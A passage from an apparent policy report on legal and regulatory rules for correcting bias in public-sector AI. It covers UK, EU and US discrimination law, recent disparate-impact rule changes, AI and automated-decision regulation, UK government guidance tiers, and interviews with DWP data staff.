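According to Waller and colleagues, UK law forbids changing an outcome because of a protected characteristic, except in special cases. One exception is positive action, which allows proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group, such as encouraging its members to apply, but rarely covers altering individual decisions. The Equality Act also lets an agency treat disabled people more favourably than others, and treat people differently by age if it can justify doing so. A separate cut-off for disabled claimants is therefore much easier to defend than one for an ethnic group.

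EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good justification. The most relevant rulings on favouring a group concern public-sector jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because officials could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. A fixed cut-off for each group looks more like the Bremen rule, while having an official assess borderline cases individually looks more like the rule the court accepted.

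In the United States, a government body that classifies people by race must show that this serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In 2024, Waller and colleagues described American law as less strict than British law because it sometimes allowed affirmative action, though they added that the practice was highly disputed. The Supreme Court had rejected race-conscious university admissions a year earlier, and the federal government has since become much stricter.

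*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows why the timing of a correction can matter. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the court also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before giving it. By analogy, correcting a model before use should be legally safer than changing its results afterwards. The case concerned employment law, however, and didn't settle how courts should treat a reweighted model.

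### The dispute over disparate impact

In American law, a neutral policy has a "disparate impact" if it disproportionately harms a group, whatever its purpose. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited disparate impact based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, federal agencies jointly promised to enforce civil rights law against discriminatory automated systems.

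President Trump reversed this approach in April 2025 with an executive order that aimed to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed the relevant provisions from that department's rules on 10 December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines a similar rule from the health department and its possible effects on racial disparities in health.

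The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court stated in 2001, so a federal department can't use regulations to forbid more. It also argues that fear of liability pushes organisations towards racial balancing, which means treating individuals differently because of their race, and that checking every policy for unequal effects is expensive.

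Supporters of the old rules reply that discriminatory intent is often impossible to prove, because people conceal their motives or don't recognise them. A disparity alone was never enough for liability, since an organisation could defend a policy that served a legitimate need if no less harmful alternative existed. The 2001 ruling also left the regulations in place, though it stopped private individuals from suing to enforce them. Ma gives the example of school discipline, where Black students have been more likely to be suspended and expelled. Advocates see such disparities as a reason to change the policies, but the administration opposes their efforts.

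Language models strengthen the arguments both for and against an effects test. A model has no intent in the legal sense, so a claimant would have to prove what the agency intended, and the model's written reasons may never mention race. An effects test would avoid this problem. But a model could also fail that test when its error rates differ by race only because base rates do, and the simplest way to remove that difference is to use separate cut-offs by race.

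The new rules don't prevent an agency from measuring disparities. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the rules are in tension with the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The rules also leave in place the disparate impact standard that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, as well as some states' own rules. In Britain and the EU, an agency may still have to justify a model that unintentionally disadvantages a protected group.

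### Rules on AI and automated decisions

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine asylum claims. The duties include risk management, human oversight and checking data for bias.

The duties apply to systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply. The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people. An agency might argue that this exemption covers a summary of an interview,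 though a summary can strongly influence the decision.

The GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency whose officials nearly always follow a model's risk score could face the same argument.

The UK has no general AI law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it. An agency can now make more of these decisions, but it must tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses special-category data, so an automated cut-off based on ethnicity would face obstacles under both data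 protection law and the Equality Act. The Home Office's summaries fall outside these rules as long as caseworkers genuinely decide the claims.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats a federal agency's AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, even if a human oversees them. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also required agencies to look for and mitigate algorithmic discrimination. Neither memorandum covers state bodies such as Nevada's unemployment agency.

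### The UK guidance on language models

The most specific official advice on corrections is the UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026. It sorts uses of language models into four levels of risk. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it:

| Risk level | Main corrections added | Main checks added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic instructions, content policies | Bias check before use, user feedback |
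| Medium | Worked examples in the prompt, output filters, human review of difficult cases | Standard bias questions, monthly automated tests |
| High | Fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, human involvement in decisions | Counterfactual tests, tests of overlapping groups, compliance audit |
| Critical | Reinforcement learning to reduce bias, mandatory human approval, appeals | Constant monitoring, monthly external audit |

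A tool that influences decisions such as hiring, lending or medical triage starts at the "high" level. It moves up one level if the content involves age, social class, open-ended writing or political topics such as immigration. Under these rules, the Home Office's asylum summaries would seem to be "critical". The guidance would then call for reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding less biased output. The Home Office could do this on a closed model such as GPT-4o only if the supplier offered such training.

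The guidance is also inconsistent about when an agency should retrain a model. The table of requirements lists fine-tuning at the high level, but *AI Insights* ends by reserving model changes for critical uses.

The guidance rates bias reduction as "moderate" for instructions and filters, and "high" for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and consensus among several models. It names no studies to support these ratings. Its closest thing to evidence is a statement that fine-tuning can lower bias scores substantially with only 30,000 examples from underrepresented groups. It gives no figure for the reduction and does not indicate whether decisions improved.

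The research covered earlier supports these ratings only in part. Correcting the data before fine-tuning worked well for Li and colleagues, but unlearning stereotypes did little to close the gaps in the language models' own predictions in Arzaghi and colleagues' tests. A filter may deserve a "moderate" rating for offensive language, but it does nothing about unequal refusals in polite letters. Consensus among models would fail if they shared a bias, as the models Karvonen and Marks tested did in hiring.

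The required tests have a sounder basis than the ratings because they include counterfactual tests, checks on overlapping groups and monitoring in live use. An agency that ran them could find out whether a correction worked on its own cases.

### What practitioners do

Waller and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone uses published bias corrections in real systems. The best account of daily practice in a welfare department is Beresford's *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector* (2023). Beresford interviewed four data scientists and two policy analysts at the DWP in 2020. They had worked on a trial at 26 job centres to see whether some claimants could deal with their work coach online instead of in person. The interviews took place before agencies used today's language models, and six people can't represent a department, but the working habits they described are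 relevant to any such tool.

When these staff discussed ethics, they often meant following data protection law. Obtaining data could take up to six months from the first request. The staff left sex, race and postcode out of their models unless a project needed them. This protects privacy, but nobody can check the results for each group unless the department keeps such data separately for testing.

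The trial's main safeguard against bias was the random assignment of claimants. It also included a check that claimants in the online and face-to-face groups received similar numbers of benefit sanctions. This check served the Treasury's requirement that the online service be as strict as the old one, and didn't show whether sanctions fell more heavily on, say, disabled claimants.

The staff found an imbalance between the two trial groups that no correction to a model would have fixed. They traced it to data collection at job centres, where some work coaches had skipped the screening questionnaire for people they considered obviously unsuitable, such as those with a visible disability or limited English, so those people were missing from the data.

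Responsibility was also divided. The data scientists worked on the data protection assessment but regarded the trial's ethics application as the policy team's job, and some weren't sure they had seen its early documents. No one described consulting claimants. Beresford found that staff felt a moral responsibility to the public but were accountable to the department and the law. Pressure to deliver quickly also left them little time to think about where bias might come from.
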